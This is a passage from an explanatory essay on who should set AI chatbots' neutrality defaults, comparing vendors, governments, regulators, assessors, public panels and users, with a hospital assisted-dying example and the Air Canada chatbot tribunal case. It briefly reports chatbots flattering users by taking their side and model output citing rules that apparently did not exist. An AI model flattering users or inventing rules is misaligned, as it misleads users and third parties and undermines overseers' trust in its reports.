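The danger is that people will choose flattery, since PARETO's raters most liked answers that took their own side. Users also can't ask for an argument they have never heard of. One person's setting can affect others. If someone tells a chatbot to take the developer's side and posts its summary of a council meeting in a neighbourhood group, the neighbours won't know about the instruction.

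OpenAI's rule that settings may change tone and perspective but not facts deals with the worst cases. When a user shares an answer, the vendor could also show which setting was used. But many people will never open the settings, so somebody else still has to choose the default.

### Dividing the decision

None of the six does well on all four tests.

| Who decides | Knowledge of the context | Interest in the outcome | Accountability | Ease of correction |
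|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Good on the product, weaker on each use | Sales and political favour | To customers and courts | Hours |
| Governments | Good on laws and public services | Staying in power | To voters and courts, where these are free | Often years |
| Regulators and professions | Good within one field | Members may compete with AI | To courts and legislatures | Months or years |
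| Assessors | Good on tests, weaker on uses | Depends on who pays | Weak | Quick to retest, no power to order changes |
| Public panels | Good on what seems fair, weaker on evidence | No product to protect, but political views | Weak once the panel ends | Slow to reconvene |
| Users | Good on their own purpose | A wish to hear agreement | Only to themselves | Seconds |

The possible decision-makers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to give each the decisions it handles best. Suppose a patient in a country that allows assisted dying asks a hospital's chatbot about it. The legislature has decided what is lawful. The medical profession decides what a patient must hear, including alternatives such as palliative care. The hospital decides that its chatbot will inform patients but not advise them. The vendor builds a model that can follow these instructions, an assessor checks that it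 does, and a panel of patients with different moral views judges whether the wording is fair. The patient can then ask how their own religion views assisted dying.

Decisions about neutrality are also divided by layer. The vendor sets the underlying model's default behaviour. The hospital can narrow that behaviour but not remove the duty to be accurate, and the patient can adjust the perspective within the hospital's limits. Outside scrutiny is most valuable at the vendor's layer, where mistakes spread furthest because thousands of services may rent the same model.

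With so many parties involved, each can blame another. If the chatbot fails to mention palliative care, the hospital may blame the model, the vendor may blame the hospital's system prompt, and the assessor may say it was not asked to test that question. The Oversight Board's study suggests that the cause could be hard to establish, because the models' output cited rules that apparently did not exist.

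In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a version of this excuse. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

The same principle could apply to slant. The organisation that offers a service would be responsible to its users for all of the service's output, and could recover its costs from a vendor or supplier who was at fault. Shops already work this way in many countries, where a customer returns a broken kettle to the shop rather than the factory. For this to work, the hospital would have to record the model version, system prompt and sources behind each answer, and the vendor would have to tell the hospital about changes.

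A slanted answer is harder to prove than a wrong fare, though, and often causes the user no loss that a court could measure. An independent reviewer would have to take such complaints, look for the same slant in many answers and publish what it found. This review matters most for general chatbots, because the vendor runs the service itself. Without it, a complaint about political slant in ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, which wrote the standard, trained the model and graded the result.
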